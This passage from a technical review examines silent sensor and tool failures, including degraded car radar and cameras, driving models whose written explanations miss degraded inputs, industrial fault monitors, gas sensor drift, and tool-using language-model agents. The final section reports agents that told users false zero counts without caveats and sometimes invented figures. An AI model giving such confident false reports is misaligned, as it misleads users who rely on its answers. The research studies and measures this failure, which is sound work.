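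The researchers then fixed the radar panels to three unnamed production cars, each with a forward radar and a camera behind the windscreen. A driver approached a stationary soft dummy car at 25 mph (40 km/h), and the researchers recorded whether the test car warned of a collision and braked by itself. The camera had a clear view throughout.

Cars 2 and 3 warned and braked in all 15 degraded conditions. Car 1 did neither in 6 of the 14 that the researchers ran:

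| Material over car 1's radar | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear epoxy | worked | worked | worked |
| Blacktop sealer | worked | failed | failed |
| Steel-reinforced epoxy | failed | failed | not run |
| Body filler and mesh | worked | worked | failed |
| Spruce needles | worked | worked | failed |

The warning and the braking always failed together, so the driver would not have been warned to brake. Once a material caused a failure, every higher severity tested also caused one. Most conditions were run only once, so any single failure could have been due to chance, but chance would be unlikely to produce this pattern.

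All three cars used sensor fusion, combining camera and radar data, so fusion alone can't explain why only car 1 failed. Stowe and colleagues suggest that car 1's software may depend more on the strength of the radar echo, which the panels changed more than the echo's position. This is conjecture, since they had no access to the software. Car 1 may instead brake only when camera and radar agree. Such a rule would prevent some needless braking but let one weak sensor disable the whole braking function. Testing each car with only the radar covered, then only the camera, would help distinguish these explanations.

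The same panels had no visible effect on adaptive cruise control, which follows a moving car at a set distance. All three cars kept an adequate gap in every test. Cruise control has much more time to detect and track the vehicle ahead, and the camera may have helped here too.

The success of cars 2 and 3 is also weaker evidence because they were tested at low speed. With the same reaction time and braking as in the hazy-camera example at the start of this report, a car needs about 20 m to stop from 25 mph and about 58 m from 50 mph, the upper end of the speeds in standard tests with a stopped car ahead. A radar that had lost half its range could pass easily at 25 mph and fail at 50. The researchers understandably chose the lower speed on the advice of their safety committee, so nobody knows how much margin the two cars had left.

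### When the cars reported a fault

To see whether car 1 could detect the problem, the researchers put the most severe steel-reinforced epoxy panel over its radar and repeated the braking test. After about three tests, or roughly 15 minutes, the dashboard reported a fault. Cruise control became unavailable, and a light showed that collision warning and emergency braking were off. Everything returned to normal once the researchers removed the panel and restarted the car.

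Car 1 therefore has a working fault monitor, but it takes about 15 minutes to detect a fault. At a steady 25 mph, a car covers 10 km in that time. The delay could be quite different on an ordinary road. Companies told Stowe and colleagues that some radars check themselves by estimating how far away they typically detect objects. Such a check needs objects to detect, and an almost empty test track has few.

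Fault messages and failures did not go together in the other cars either. Car 3 reported faults during the braking tests although it braked every time, and car 2 never reported anything. From the driver's seat, car 3 would have seemed the least reliable of the three. (Stowe and colleagues are inconsistent about whether car 1 also reported faults in the original braking tests. They mention such errors in one place, but describe them only for the repeat test in another.)

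Before the tests, the researchers interviewed four carmakers, four suppliers and a trade association for repair services. Several manufacturers told them that if a health check found degraded performance, the car would disable the function. At least one interviewee added that a function may keep running when the extent of the degradation is hard to measure. Car 1 fits both accounts, because it disabled the function, but only after a period in which the function was already useless and still appeared to be on. Designs that switch to other sensors or a slower mode depend on the same fault monitor, so they would have switched just as late.

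### Lane keeping

For the lane tests, the researchers covered the cameras of cars 1 and 3. A driver took each car along a straight test track at 35 mph and drifted over the lane lines. The researchers later compared video of the road with the lane lines and warnings shown on the dashboard. They did 21 runs, one for each condition.

Even with a clean camera view, Car 1 failed to detect the dashed yellow line on the left about 60% of the time. It detected the solid white line on the right more often. Tint, sealant and shellac made it much worse at detecting both lines, while the film from plastic fumes mainly affected detection of the left one. The size of these effects is very uncertain because the baseline was so poor and each condition was run only once.

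Car 3 had a better baseline, and its results did not get steadily worse with severity. A medium layer of sealant caused few errors, but the low and high layers caused more. Twelve coats of shellac caused fewer errors than three or six. The researchers noticed fewer air bubbles in the panel with twelve coats. Bubbles bend light, so that panel may have given the clearest view of the three.

When a mild version of a material stopped car 1 from detecting any lane lines, the researchers skipped the more severe versions, assuming those would be at least as bad. That assumption was wrong for sealant and shellac on car 3, so it may not have held for car 1 either. It would also be a poor basis for a fault threshold, because a camera that works with one amount of dirt on it may fail with less.

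The study shows that emergency braking in at least one production car can stop working before the car reports a fault. It covers three cars on straight roads at low speeds, with imitation damage, and doesn't measure how often real cars carry damage like this. It also doesn't cover the glare and fog that prompted the US investigation of Tesla.

### Driving models that explain their actions

Some newer driving systems use a vision-language-action model, a single network that takes in camera images and produces both a planned path and a written reason for it. People or programs can read the written reason, which gives them a new way to look for problems. *Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) tested whether the written reason reveals the effect of degraded images.

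Researchers at the chipmaker NVIDIA tested Alpamayo R1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on 1,996 recorded driving scenes. For each scene, the model planned 64 points along a path covering the next 6.4 seconds. The researchers then added noise, fog, darkness or brightness to the images and ran the model again. The planned path was on average 2.00 m from the one the car took when the images were clean, and 2.30 m from it under the most severe noise.

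Changes in individual scenes were much larger than that small average increase, and the written reasons gave little sign of them. In one case, the model's reason for its plan changed from keeping its distance from a vehicle directly ahead to staying in lane because nothing needed attention, although the vehicle was still there. The text stayed fluent, expressed the same confidence on clean and degraded images, and did not mention the poor view.

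Priyadershi and Frtunikj then tried a monitor that raised an alarm if the explanation for the degraded image differed by even one word from the explanation for the clean one. They counted a path as unsafe if it deviated by more than 5 m from the path planned on the clean image. The last column below is the share of unsafe paths multiplied by the share of those that the monitor missed.

| Condition | Unsafe paths | Unsafe paths caught (recall) | False alarms on other paths | Unsafe paths with no alarm, per 100 scenes |
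|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild noise | 18.8% | 78.7% | 4.1% | 4 |
| Moderate noise | 48.5% | 60.1% | 11.3% | 19 |
| Severe noise | 70.6% | 63.3% | 27.1% | 26 |
| Light fog | 18.1% | 76.5% | 3.7% | 4 |
| Heavy fog | 47.3% | 60.0% | 10.2% | 19 |
| Darkness | 51.7% | 63.5% | 12.8% | 19 |

Recall fell from 78.7% under mild noise to 63.3% under severe noise, and was slightly lower than that under moderate noise and heavy fog. The number of misses grew much faster than recall fell, because unsafe paths also became more common. Under severe noise, about a quarter of all scenes had an unsafe path and an unchanged explanation. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suspect that when the image carries less information, the part of the model that writes the text falls back on phrases that are usually true of driving, while the part that plans the path has no such fallback.

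"Unsafe" needs some care here, though. When the explanation changed, the average deviation was 21.8 m, compared with 4.1 m when it stayed the same. These can't be typical distances between the two paths, because both paths were on average only about 2 m from the real one. The figure appears to combine all 64 points:

deviation = √(d₁² + d₂² + … + d₆₄²),

where each d is the distance between the two paths at one point. If every point moves by the same amount, the deviation is eight times that amount. So 21.8 m corresponds to about 2.7 m per point, and the 5 m limit to only 0.6 m. Priyadershi and Frtunikj describe a deviation above 5 m as enough to cross several lanes at highway speed, but 0.6 m is well short of one lane. A changed path may also be just as good as the original. Many of the "unsafe" paths were probably harmless, and the table is better evidence about changes in the plan than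 about crashes.

Some of the agreement between text and path may also come from randomness in how the model chooses words. The researchers fixed the random seed, but a tiny change in the image can still change the word it picks. Mild noise changed 18% of the explanations while raising the average path error by only 0.01 m. Running the clean images with several seeds would show how often the text and path change because of random word choice alone.

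The largest obstacle to using this monitor is that it needs a clean copy of each image, which a car in fog doesn't have. Priyadershi and Frtunikj acknowledge this and propose comparing explanations from one moment to the next instead. That might catch a sudden splash of mud but would probably miss slowly thickening haze, just as a self-updating baseline misses slow drift. The model also takes 8 to 15 seconds per scene, which is currently too slow for driving.

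Six standard image-cleaning filters reduced the average deviation of about 22 m by at most 0.7 m, which was not statistically significant. The filters seemed to help where the original deviation was large and to do harm where it was small, and the researchers conclude that a car should filter only badly degraded images. But this pattern could arise even if the filters did nothing useful, because unusually large deviations tend to shrink on a second attempt and unusually small ones tend to grow.

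Under severe noise, the model's average error also rose most in the scenes where a mistake would matter most, by 0.36 m in scenes with stop signals and by 0.34 m in scenes where the car followed another vehicle. On clean images, the model did best at following another vehicle, so a developer who looked only at clean scores would have had the least reason to worry about that task.

### A robot that plans by predicting

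Robots can also plan with a world model, a network that predicts what the robot would observe after a given series of actions. The planner tries many series of actions in the model and chooses the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal. A degraded image passes through several steps before it affects the robot's movements, and *Beyond Task Success* (Lee and Zhang, 2026) measured its effect at each step.

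Their main test was a simulated drawer task. They ran the same 50 tasks with clean images and with each of ten degradations, such as blur, darkness, water drops and delayed frames. For each degradation they recorded how much the network's internal representation of the scene changed, and how much of that change remained in its predictions a few steps ahead. They also took the plan that ranked first of 300 on clean images and checked where it ranked on degraded ones.

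| Condition | Share of the change left in predictions | Median rank of the plan that was best on clean images | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | – | 1 | 60% |
| Low light | 5% | 1 | 52% |
| Overexposure | 8% | 1 | 50% |
| Delay of 5 steps | 33% | 32 | 66% |
| Delay of 10 steps | 71% | 89.5 | 66% |

The robot completed slightly more tasks with delayed images than with clean ones, although its predictions and plans had suggested that delays would do the most damage. It completed fewer tasks in low light or overexposure than with clean images, even though its first choice of plan had usually stayed the same. Motion blur changed the internal representation more than any other degradation, but it lowered success by 8 percentage points, compared with 10 for overexposure.

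With 50 tasks, each percentage point is half a task, and every confidence interval for a change in success included zero. A difference of one task determines the ranking of blur and overexposure. The pooled results are somewhat clearer. The robot completed 30 tasks with clean images. When those tasks were repeated with degraded images, it failed 32 of 150 runs across the five degradations that altered the images themselves, and 4 of 150 across the five that altered their timing. The gap is large, although the 300 runs are not independent because they repeat the same 30 tasks.

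Among those 150 runs in each group, the robot's final error increased about as often with altered images (85 runs) as with altered timing (79 runs). However, it increased by at least 40 mm in 32 runs with altered images and only 3 with altered timing, and almost all the new failures were among these runs. A monitor that tracks average error could therefore miss most of the errors that matter to an operator.

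It is unclear why the delays did so little harm. Lee and Zhang point out that different plans can reach the same goal and that the robot can correct an early mistake when it plans again. The task may also have helped, since a drawer stays where it is while the robot works from old images. Pedestrians move, so the result doesn't show that a car can tolerate the same delays.

Two of the timing tests show that an alarm based on the size of the change in the planner's internal representation would have treated two faults as equal, although they affected planning very differently. The planner uses three recent images. Replacing the middle one with an older image changed the internal representation by 0.790 on Lee and Zhang's scale, and replacing the newest one with the image before it changed it by 0.792. With the newest image out of date, 57% of the change remained in the predictions and the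 median rank of the original best plan fell from 1 to 19. With the middle image out of date, only 4% remained and the median rank stayed at 1.

A smaller test with a different task, moving a cube, showed a wider gap between internal change and success. Lee and Zhang chose 17 tasks that the same planner completed with clean images. Blur changed the representation almost twice as much as low light did, yet the robot completed 14 of the tasks with blur and only 8 in low light. A fault threshold on internal change set just high enough to avoid flagging the blur would also have missed the low light, which made the robot fail more than half of its tasks. In a second world model, called LeWM, the representation barely changed with blur but changed strongly in low light, and the robot completed 11 of 15 tasks with blur and 2 in low light. Internal change was larger in the more harmful condition for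 LeWM but not for the first planner, so a monitor that works for one planner may need to be fully retested on another.

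## Industrial process data with small faults and sensor drift

A chemical plant may have hundreds of sensors, each reporting a single number. Physics and control loops make many of these readings depend on one another, and a small fault can change those relationships while every reading is still within its own limits. Plant monitors therefore check the readings together.

### Hotelling's T² and the squared prediction error

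Classical monitors use principal component analysis (PCA) to model normal operation. Engineers take readings from a period when the plant ran well, subtract each sensor's average and divide by its standard deviation. PCA finds the direction in which these scaled readings vary most. Each later direction is at right angles to all the earlier ones and captures the most remaining variation. The engineers keep the first p directions, which describe how the readings normally vary together.

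For new scaled readings x₁, …, x_m, let tᵢ be the distance along direction i and λᵢ the normal variance along it. Let x̂ⱼ be the value for sensor j when the readings are rebuilt from the p directions alone. The monitor computes two statistics:

T² = t₁²/λ₁ + … + t_p²/λ_p

SPE = (x₁ − x̂₁)² + … + (x_m − x̂_m)²

Hotelling's T² is large when the plant's readings move unusually far in a direction in which they normally vary. It measures Mahalanobis distance along only the directions that the engineers kept in the model. The squared prediction error (SPE, also called Q) is large when sensor readings no longer vary together as they used to.

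Suppose a closed vessel averages 80 °C and 5.0 bar, with standard deviations of 2 °C and 0.1 bar and a correlation of 0.95 between the two readings. Separate alarms set at three standard deviations would not go off between 74 and 86 °C or between 4.7 and 5.3 bar. PCA on the standardized readings finds one direction in which both rise together, with a variance of 1.95, and another in which one rises as the other falls, with a variance of 0.05. If the engineers keep only the first direction and allow a 1% false alarm rate for each statistic, the limits are 6.63 for T² and 0.05 × 6.63 = 0.33 for SPE.

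| Reading | In standard deviations | T² (limit 6.63) | SPE (limit 0.33) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83 °C and 5.03 bar | 1.5 and 0.3 | 0.8 | **0.72** |
| 85.4 °C and 5.27 bar | 2.7 and 2.7 | **7.5** | 0 |

Each reading in the first row is normal on its own, but at 83 °C the pressure is usually about 5.14 bar. The thermometer may be reading high or the pressure sensor low, and SPE doesn't show which. In the second row the two readings are consistent with each other, but the vessel is unusually hot.

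### Small faults in a simulated plant

Much of the published evidence comes from the Tennessee Eastman process, a chemical plant simulation published in 1993. It has 52 varying signals, usually recorded every three minutes, and about 20 standard faults. Three are notoriously hard to detect. Fault 3 is a step change in the temperature of one feed, fault 9 is random variation in the same temperature, and fault 15 is a sticking valve in the condenser's cooling water.

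In *Fault detection in the Tennessee Eastman benchmark process*, Rato and Reis (2013) first adjusted each method's limits on a separate fault-free run until it gave a 1% false-alarm rate. They did this because limits calculated from theory can produce widely different false-alarm rates, which makes detection rates impossible to compare. Their own method predicts the current readings from earlier ones and monitors the prediction errors.

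The table compares their results with those in Zhang's *Graph Autoencoder for Process Monitoring* (2026). Zhang's neural network learns which sensors influence which and then reconstructs their readings. Detection is the share of readings that raise an alarm after the fault starts.

| Fault | PCA, T² | PCA, SPE | Rato and Reis's method (one of two statistics) | Zhang's network | Zhang's false alarms before the fault |
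|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.6% | 0.6% | 2.1% | 17.9% | 12.9% |
| 9 | 3.4% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 16.8% | 5.1% |
| 15 | 3.5% | 0.7% | 38.5% | 21.9% | 4.5% |
| 5 (condenser cooling-water temperature) | 25.7% | 21.7% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 7.1% |
| 19 (undisclosed cause) | 11.5% | 5.9% | 97.1% | 67.9% | 6.5% |
| Average of all 21 | 57% | 60% | 84% | 82% | 5.9% |

PCA's T² raised an alarm on about 3.5% of readings for each of the three hard faults. This is above 1%, more likely because the limits were slightly too tight for new data than because T² detected the faults. Such different faults would be unlikely to produce nearly equal detection rates.

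Many researchers leave the three faults out. *Deep Compression of Neural Networks for Fault Detection* (2021) says this is a common rule because the faults cause no observable change in the mean, variance or higher-order variances of the data. Rato and Reis's result for fault 15 suggests that this view is too pessimistic. Their method monitors the order in which readings follow one another, which a sticking valve may change without changing the averages.

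Missing a fault may also do little harm. *Fault Detection and Identification using Bayesian Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) describes "controllable" faults, which the control system compensates for so well that the process hardly changes. But compensation can hide a fault that matters. For fault 5, the PCA statistics fell back below their limits while the fault was still present, and Rato and Reis warn that an operator could wrongly conclude that the plant had recovered. A controller that is already compensating for one fault may also be less able to compensate for the next.

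### Whether the newer gains survive a fixed false-alarm rate

Zhang's network seems to detect faults 3 and 9 several times as often as the 2013 methods, but it also raises many more false alarms. Its average false alarm rate of 5.9% is the highest of the eight methods Zhang compared. At one reading every three minutes, that amounts to 28 false alarms a day. Zhang had set each of the two limits for a 1% false alarm rate, so the total should have been 2% at most.

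Most of the network's apparent gain on the hard faults comes from a looser alarm limit. If the scores follow bell curves, the network's 12.9% false alarm rate and 17.9% detection rate for fault 3 correspond to a shift of 0.21 standard deviations. By this rough calculation, a limit that gave 1% false alarms would let the network detect about 2% of the readings for fault 3, 5% for fault 9 and 8% for fault 15. Zhang's comparison offers a more direct check, in which the method with the fewest false alarms, at 1.2%, detected 3.1%, 2.3% and 5.3% for the same three faults.

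On average, the 2013 method detected slightly more than the 2026 network and raised far fewer false alarms. The two studies used test runs of the same design but perhaps not the same data. The older method's false-alarm rate in those runs may also have been somewhat above 1%.

One recent gain does hold at equal false-alarm rates. *High-Dimensional Statistical Process Control via Manifold Fitting and Learning* (2025) ran ten copies of the simulator together and put a weak version of a fault into one of them. Its method, which fits a curved surface to normal data, beat two alternatives on faults 3 and 4 at the larger of the fault sizes tested. But all the methods gave a false alarm about every 20 readings, which would be one an hour at the usual three-minute interval. An operator would need a much stricter limit, and the advantage might not hold at that limit.

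*Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks for Fault Detection and Structural Learning* (Ammar Khodja, Voisin and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROC, which does not require choosing a limit. The network scored 0.500, 0.537 and 0.519 on faults 3, 9 and 15, which is close to guessing. This is weak evidence that the faults are undetectable, because the network also scored only 0.515 on fault 4, which PCA's SPE detects in 98% of readings. A likely cause of the low scores is that the software subtracts each sensor's average over a window of 50 readings before passing that window to the network. This removes any constant offset. Six of the seven step faults had an AUROC of 0.70 or less, while every random-variation fault except fault 9 scored at least 0.88.

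*Comparative Performance of Machine Learning Architectures for Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (2026), by the same group, reports the highest figure, but for a different task. A network trained on labelled examples of 20 fault types named the right type about 99% of the time. If all types were equally common, a classifier that could only guess among the three hard faults (3, 9 and 15) would be right at most 90% of the time. So either the data contain more information about these faults than methods without labels can find, or the test examples were too similar to the training ones, for instance because they came from the same simulated runs. Either way, real plants seldom have labelled examples of their faults. The paper's separate table of detection results leaves out all three hard faults.

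### Recordings from real plants

Data from simulated plants is cleaner than data from real ones. *Beyond Tennessee Eastman* (2026) tested 30 detectors, 26 of them deep-learning methods, on recordings from two distillation processes in a pilot plant at the Technical University of Munich. Average scores were far below those usually reported for the Tennessee Eastman simulator, and no method was consistently the best. The study reported summary scores rather than detection rates at a fixed false-alarm rate, so it doesn't show how many faults an operator would catch.

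Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, fixed the false-alarm rate at 0.1%, which is about three false alarms a day with one reading every 30 seconds. Blakely added the same kinds of artificial disturbance to data from the Tennessee Eastman simulator and to recordings from a real test loop that circulates liquid sodium. The study concerns deliberate interference, but one disturbance was a slow sensor drift with occasional dropouts, which could equally come from wear. The table gives the share of disturbed readings that the best detector of each kind flagged at the second of four severity levels.

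| Disturbance | Classical, simulator | Classical, real loop | Neural, simulator | Neural, real loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor drift | 100% | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| Oscillating flow | 100% | 6% | 34% | 1% |

The classical group includes T² and PCA reconstruction error, so an old method still caught the drift in real data. Even at 10%, neural detectors could well produce enough flags for an operator to notice. A detector that scores every reading would flag about 12 an hour during the drift, compared with one false alarm every eight hours in normal operation.

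The comparison can't isolate the effect of using real data, because the two processes differ and Blakely scaled each disturbance to the normal range of its process. The test period also fell within the training period, which might favour some kinds of detector over others.

A detector that monitors only how fast readings change can miss faults that don't make them change faster. On the real loop, one such detector had an AUROC of 0.50 for a constant offset, which leaves the differences between successive readings unchanged. For sensors stuck at a fixed value it scored about 0.44, worse than guessing, because a stuck sensor's readings vary less than a healthy one's. PCA reconstruction separated the stuck sensors from normal data almost perfectly. A plant that keeps only a few detectors should therefore choose ones that measure different things.

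### Gas sensors over 36 months

Artificial drift is usually smoother than real drift. In 2012, Vergara and colleagues published the best-known recordings of real drift. According to *AutoML for Multi-Class Anomaly Compensation of Sensor Drift* (2025), they exposed 16 metal-oxide gas sensors to six gases, including ammonia and ethanol, and made 13,910 recordings over 36 months. They also left a five-month gap so that the sensors would become contaminated. The recordings are grouped by month into ten batches, and the drift worsens over time.

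A gas classifier can fail silently as its sensors age. Suppose sensor A responds twice as strongly as sensor B to ethanol and 1.5 times as strongly to acetone, and the classifier uses a ratio of 1.75 to separate the two gases. If sensor A then loses 20% of its sensitivity, ethanol gives a ratio of 1.6, and the classifier labels it acetone every time. T² and SPE may both stay low because the readings resemble ordinary acetone.

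Correction methods differ mainly in what they need from the operator. Vergara and colleagues combined classifiers trained on successive batches, which requires newly labelled gas samples. Component correction periodically exposes the sensors to a reference gas, finds the direction in which the reference readings drift and removes that direction from all readings. Domain adaptation needs only unlabelled new readings, and adjusts the model until it represents old and new readings similarly. *Unsupervised Attention-Based Multi-Source Domain Adaptation Framework for Drift Compensation* (2024) uses this approach on the grounds that labels are typically available only from the start of data collection. If the mixture of gases has also changed, domain adaptation may wrongly correct for that change as if it were drift.

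*Detecting Gas Vapor Leaks Using Uncalibrated Sensors* (2019) trained neural networks on the first ten months of data and found them generally more accurate on the remaining months than the 2012 ensemble. *Sensor Drift Compensation via Olfactory system and Reservoir Computing* (2026) reports consistently better results than the ensemble, a component-correction method and a domain-adaptation method. The data are laboratory recordings from a single sensor array in a 60 ml chamber, so a method that does well on them may have adapted to the peculiarities of that array.

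Drift can also make a classifier look better than it is. *Drift in a Popular Metal Oxide Sensor Dataset Reveals Limitations* (2021) examined a different dataset, which Vergara and colleagues recorded in a wind tunnel and published in 2013. The sensors' response before any gas arrived was often enough to predict which gas would follow, because it revealed when the recording took place. Published accuracies for that dataset are therefore probably too high. Trying to classify recordings from the response before the gas arrives would be a worthwhile check on any drift dataset.

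### Redundant sensors

Plants often install two sensors for an important quantity and raise an alarm when they disagree. If both measure the temperature T, with errors b₁ and b₂, the difference is

(T + b₁ + noise₁) − (T + b₂ + noise₂) = b₁ − b₂ + noise.

The true temperature cancels out, so the check works even while the tank heats up or cools down.

Suppose two sensors are each read once a minute with random noise of 0.5 °C, and an alarm sounds if the hourly average of the difference between them passes 1 °C. One sensor starts to drift by 0.01 °C a day. Noise will probably trigger the alarm around day 78. The daily average of the difference has a standard deviation of only about 0.02 °C if the noise is independent. By day 10 this average is about 0.1 °C, more than five standard deviations from zero. An engineer who plots it could see the trend, predict that it will reach the limit around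 day 100, and recalibrate months earlier. The plot doesn't show which sensor is drifting, though a third sensor usually would.

The same subtraction hides any drift the sensors share. If one drifts by 0.010 °C a day and the other by 0.009 °C, the difference grows by only 0.001 °C a day and takes about 1,000 days to reach 1 °C. By then the sensors are wrong by 10 °C and 9 °C. Sensors of the same make and age, exposed to the same dirt, are likely to drift together, and so are sensors calibrated against the same faulty reference. If a controller uses them to hold the temperature steady, the display will show a constant value while the real temperature changes.

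T² can detect a shared drift once the readings leave their normal range. When Blakely shifted several temperature sensors together in the sodium-loop recordings, the best classical detector flagged every disturbed reading. T² can't detect drift in the controlled tank, because the readings there stay constant. Detecting that drift requires a sensor of a different type, a calculation from other quantities such as heat flow, or regular calibration against a trusted reference.

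### Alarm floods and wider limits

A limit tight enough to catch small faults is easy to set on one sensor, but false alarms add up across a plant. If each of 500 sensors gives one false alarm a week, an operator gets 71 a day, or about one every 20 minutes. Real faults add more alarms because each can push many related readings past their limits. *A Framework for Plant Topology Extraction Using Process Mining and Alarm Data* (2020) gave each of 41 measurements in its simulated version of the Tennessee Eastman plant a high and a low alarm, for a total of 82.

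The ISA-18.2 standard for alarm management defines an alarm flood as more than ten alarms in ten minutes for one operator. In the last 11 minutes before the 1994 explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, two operators received 275 alarms, according to Britain's Health and Safety Executive.

Plants can reduce the number of alarms by widening limits or adding delays. A delay timer raises an alarm only if a reading stays past its limit for a set time, which also stops "chattering", where a reading near the limit repeatedly triggers the alarm. The two remedies hinder the detection of small faults to very different degrees. The table uses the earlier tank sensor, with one reading a minute and an offset of one standard deviation (0.5 °C).

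| Alarm setting | False alarms from a healthy sensor | Average time to detect the offset |
|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 33 a day | 6 minutes |
| 2 standard deviations, three readings in a row | one in 60 days | 5 hours |
| 4.23 standard deviations | one in 60 days | 27 hours |
| CUSUM | one in 60 days | 19 minutes |

For the same number of false alarms, the delay detects the offset about five times sooner than the wider limit. These figures assume independent readings. A harmless disturbance that lasts ten minutes would still trigger an alarm after a three-minute delay, so a real plant would need a longer delay. CUSUM is much faster than either method. *Fault Detection using Empirical Mode Decomposition based PCA and CUSUM* (Du and Du) combines it with PCA to detect three Tennessee Eastman faults.

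Alarm settings can also change with conditions. *Adaptive Design of Alarm Systems in Industrial Processes*, by Asaadi, Aslanseefat and colleagues, proposes a method for optimizing alarm systems in real time. This could avoid using one wide limit for all conditions, but settings that follow recent data might also follow a slow drift, as a self-updating baseline does.

Wider limits are reasonable if operators stop reacting to frequent alarms. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) gives alert fatigue and loss of trust as reasons to control the false-alarm rate, but it assumes these effects without measuring them. It sets the limit by conformal prediction, using the scores of normal readings held back from training.

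Liu (2026) applied this idea to working equipment, using 5.2 million ten-minute records from 36 wind turbines. Liu fitted PCA to an earlier period of normal operation and used a later one to set the alarm limit. Liu chose a false-alarm rate of 0.5% using 23 of the turbines and kept the other 13 for testing. If that rate held in operation, each turbine would give a false alarm about every 33 hours, and an operator responsible for all 36 would get roughly one an hour.

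## Audits and experiments with faulty tool results in language-model agents

A language-model agent usually gets one reply to each request and has nothing to compare it with, whereas a plant monitor can compare each sensor with others that should agree with it. In the people search described at the start of this report, the ignored company-size filter was discovered only because a second search without that filter returned the same 160,884 people.

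Li and colleagues turned this comparison into an automated test, SilentProbe, and ran it on commercial services from 27 vendors.

### How SilentProbe detects an ignored filter

A request to a service contains parameters, such as job level or company size. For each parameter, SilentProbe sends one request without it, one with a valid value, and several with altered values that a language model might write, such as "vice_president" for "vp". It then compares the number of results and the first five rows that each request returns.

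| Reply to the altered value | Verdict |
|---|---|
| An error | Honest error |
| Same as the reply to the valid value | The service understood the variant |
| Empty, although the valid value gave results | Silent failure: false zero |
| Same as the reply without the parameter | Silent failure: ignored filter |
| Anything else | Silent failure: the service reinterpreted the value |

The comparison needs some tolerance because live databases change. One search returned 3,216,043 results and then 3,216,042 two calls later. The comparison also needs a large set of results, since a working filter may remove nothing from a short list. Li and colleagues tested 19 free-text parameters to see whether services always ignored them. Nine seemed to have no effect, but only two of these cases were conclusive, because they had more than 246 million rows each. The other seven had between 2 and 50 rows.

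They also excluded 42 of the 135 parameters they probed because even a valid value didn't change the results. Some of those services may ignore the parameter, so the failure rates below could be too low.

### Constraints in schemas and in prose

Services publish a schema, a machine-readable description of the parameters they accept. If the schema lists the allowed values, ordinary software can reject a wrong one before sending the request. Often the schema specifies only that the value is text, and a sentence for human readers, which no software enforces, explains which text will work.

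Li and colleagues audited 721,320 parameters in 2,501 public schema documents. Only 7.5% of the parameters had a list of allowed values, and 15.2% had any constraint that software could check. Many of the others, such as free-text search boxes, need no constraint, so these figures don't measure how many parameters are faulty. In 40.1% of the documents, at least one constraint was stated only in prose, which is a more direct sign of a problem.

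That share is high partly because the documents are long, averaging 288 parameters each. At most about 2.4% of all parameters had a constraint stated only in prose. When Li and colleagues ran the same audit on Monid, a commercial gateway that lets agents call many vendors, the share of parameters was up to 9.7%, about four times as high. They suggest that programs generate many public schemas from source code, which already contains the list of values, while people who write descriptions for agents tend to explain the values in a sentence. If so, tools made for agents are more prone to this fault than ordinary ones.

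The live tests covered 219 altered values across 71 parameters. Services interpreted 47 of these values correctly. Of the other 172, 111 broke a machine-checkable constraint, and all of them produced an explicit error. The remaining 61 broke a constraint stated only in prose, and 44 of those failed silently.

The perfect score comes almost entirely from Monid, which checks every request against the schema. Its check produced 110 of the 111 honest errors, so those requests never reached a vendor. The result shows that a validator enforces what a schema states, but not that vendors handle such constraints any better, and an agent that called them directly might get silent failures there too. Differences between vendors also seem to matter more than Li and colleagues acknowledge. In their breakdown by vendor, which has slightly larger totals, one vendor accounts for 12 of the 18 honest errors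 on prose-only constraints.

The validator's error messages were also more useful than the vendors' own rejections, which indicated only that the input was invalid. The validator identified the faulty parameter and listed the legal values, so an agent could correct its request.

Li and colleagues disclose their affiliation with the organization that runs Monid, and these tests suggest that a gateway with a validator is useful. However, the audit of public documents doesn't depend on Monid, and they released an identifier for every live call so that others can check the results.

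### Examples, full lists and incomplete lists

Next, Li and colleagues gave ordinary search tasks to twelve language models from eight families. The tasks used three parameters from one people-search service, all with constraints stated only in prose. The descriptions of two parameters listed every accepted value, and only 9 of the models' 178 calls with these parameters failed silently. When asked for people with a "verified" email address, for example, the models correctly wrote "valid" every time.

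The third parameter was the person's department. Its description gave one example, "executive", out of about 18 accepted values. When the task was to find engineers or staff in human resources, customer service or information security, all 88 calls used a term that the service did not accept. For instance, "human_resources" returned nothing because the accepted value was "hr". Since every model failed the same way, a stronger model would probably not have helped much.

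Putting the accepted values into the schema reduced these failures from 88 of 88 to 0 of 89. The fix is easy and apparently very effective, but a call counts as a success here if it returns any people, even the wrong ones. None of the accepted values that Li and colleagues found means engineering, so a model asked for engineers would have to pick something close, such as "it" or "product", and the user would get a plausible list of the wrong people.

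Li and colleagues saw this kind of substitution with another vendor, a car-sales service that described a parameter as "Vehicle condition: used or new". The service also accepted "cpo", for certified pre-owned cars. All 23 calls that should have asked for certified cars asked for "used" ones, and the service returned 21 ordinary used cars. They call this a semantic downgrade. SilentProbe can't detect it, because the request is valid and the filter works. Detecting it requires knowing what the user wanted. The schema fix solved the problem here because the list then included "cpo".

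In *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, Roig (2025) read 900 records of three models working with files and databases. When something named in the task was missing, the models often replaced it with a plausible alternative.

Missing documentation does no harm when the model can guess the convention. A third service's documentation listed no accepted values for its language parameter, and the service returned nothing for full names such as "English", but every model used the standard codes "en", "es" and "fr".

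The number of tool parameters also matters. When Li and colleagues showed the models the full list of 20, two models in every call filled in a value they could not have known, such as a marker for the next page of results, while five others never did. Each extra parameter a model fills in is another chance for a silent failure, so the researchers recommend showing agents only the parameters they need. Their main tests used a list of three.

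### What agents told users about empty results

A false zero does little harm if the agent recognizes it. To test whether models do, Li and colleagues let them read the replies and search again before writing an answer. In 94 of these runs, the last reply was empty, although the true answer was in the millions.

The models tried a different value in 11 of the 94 runs (12%), and none of those attempts succeeded. Several models looking for information-security staff tried "security", "cybersecurity" and "infosec", but the service filed these people under "it". One model removed the department filter and got 42,619,384 people. Reporting that number as the answer would have been a worse error than the zero.

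In 41% of the runs, the model told the user that no such people existed, and in 28% it did so without a caveat. One answer read, "There are no people who work in human resources at US companies." In 12% of the runs, the model invented a figure, such as 120,000 people in human resources. When the service returned real data, the models did not claim that no such people existed, so the empty replies caused these errors.

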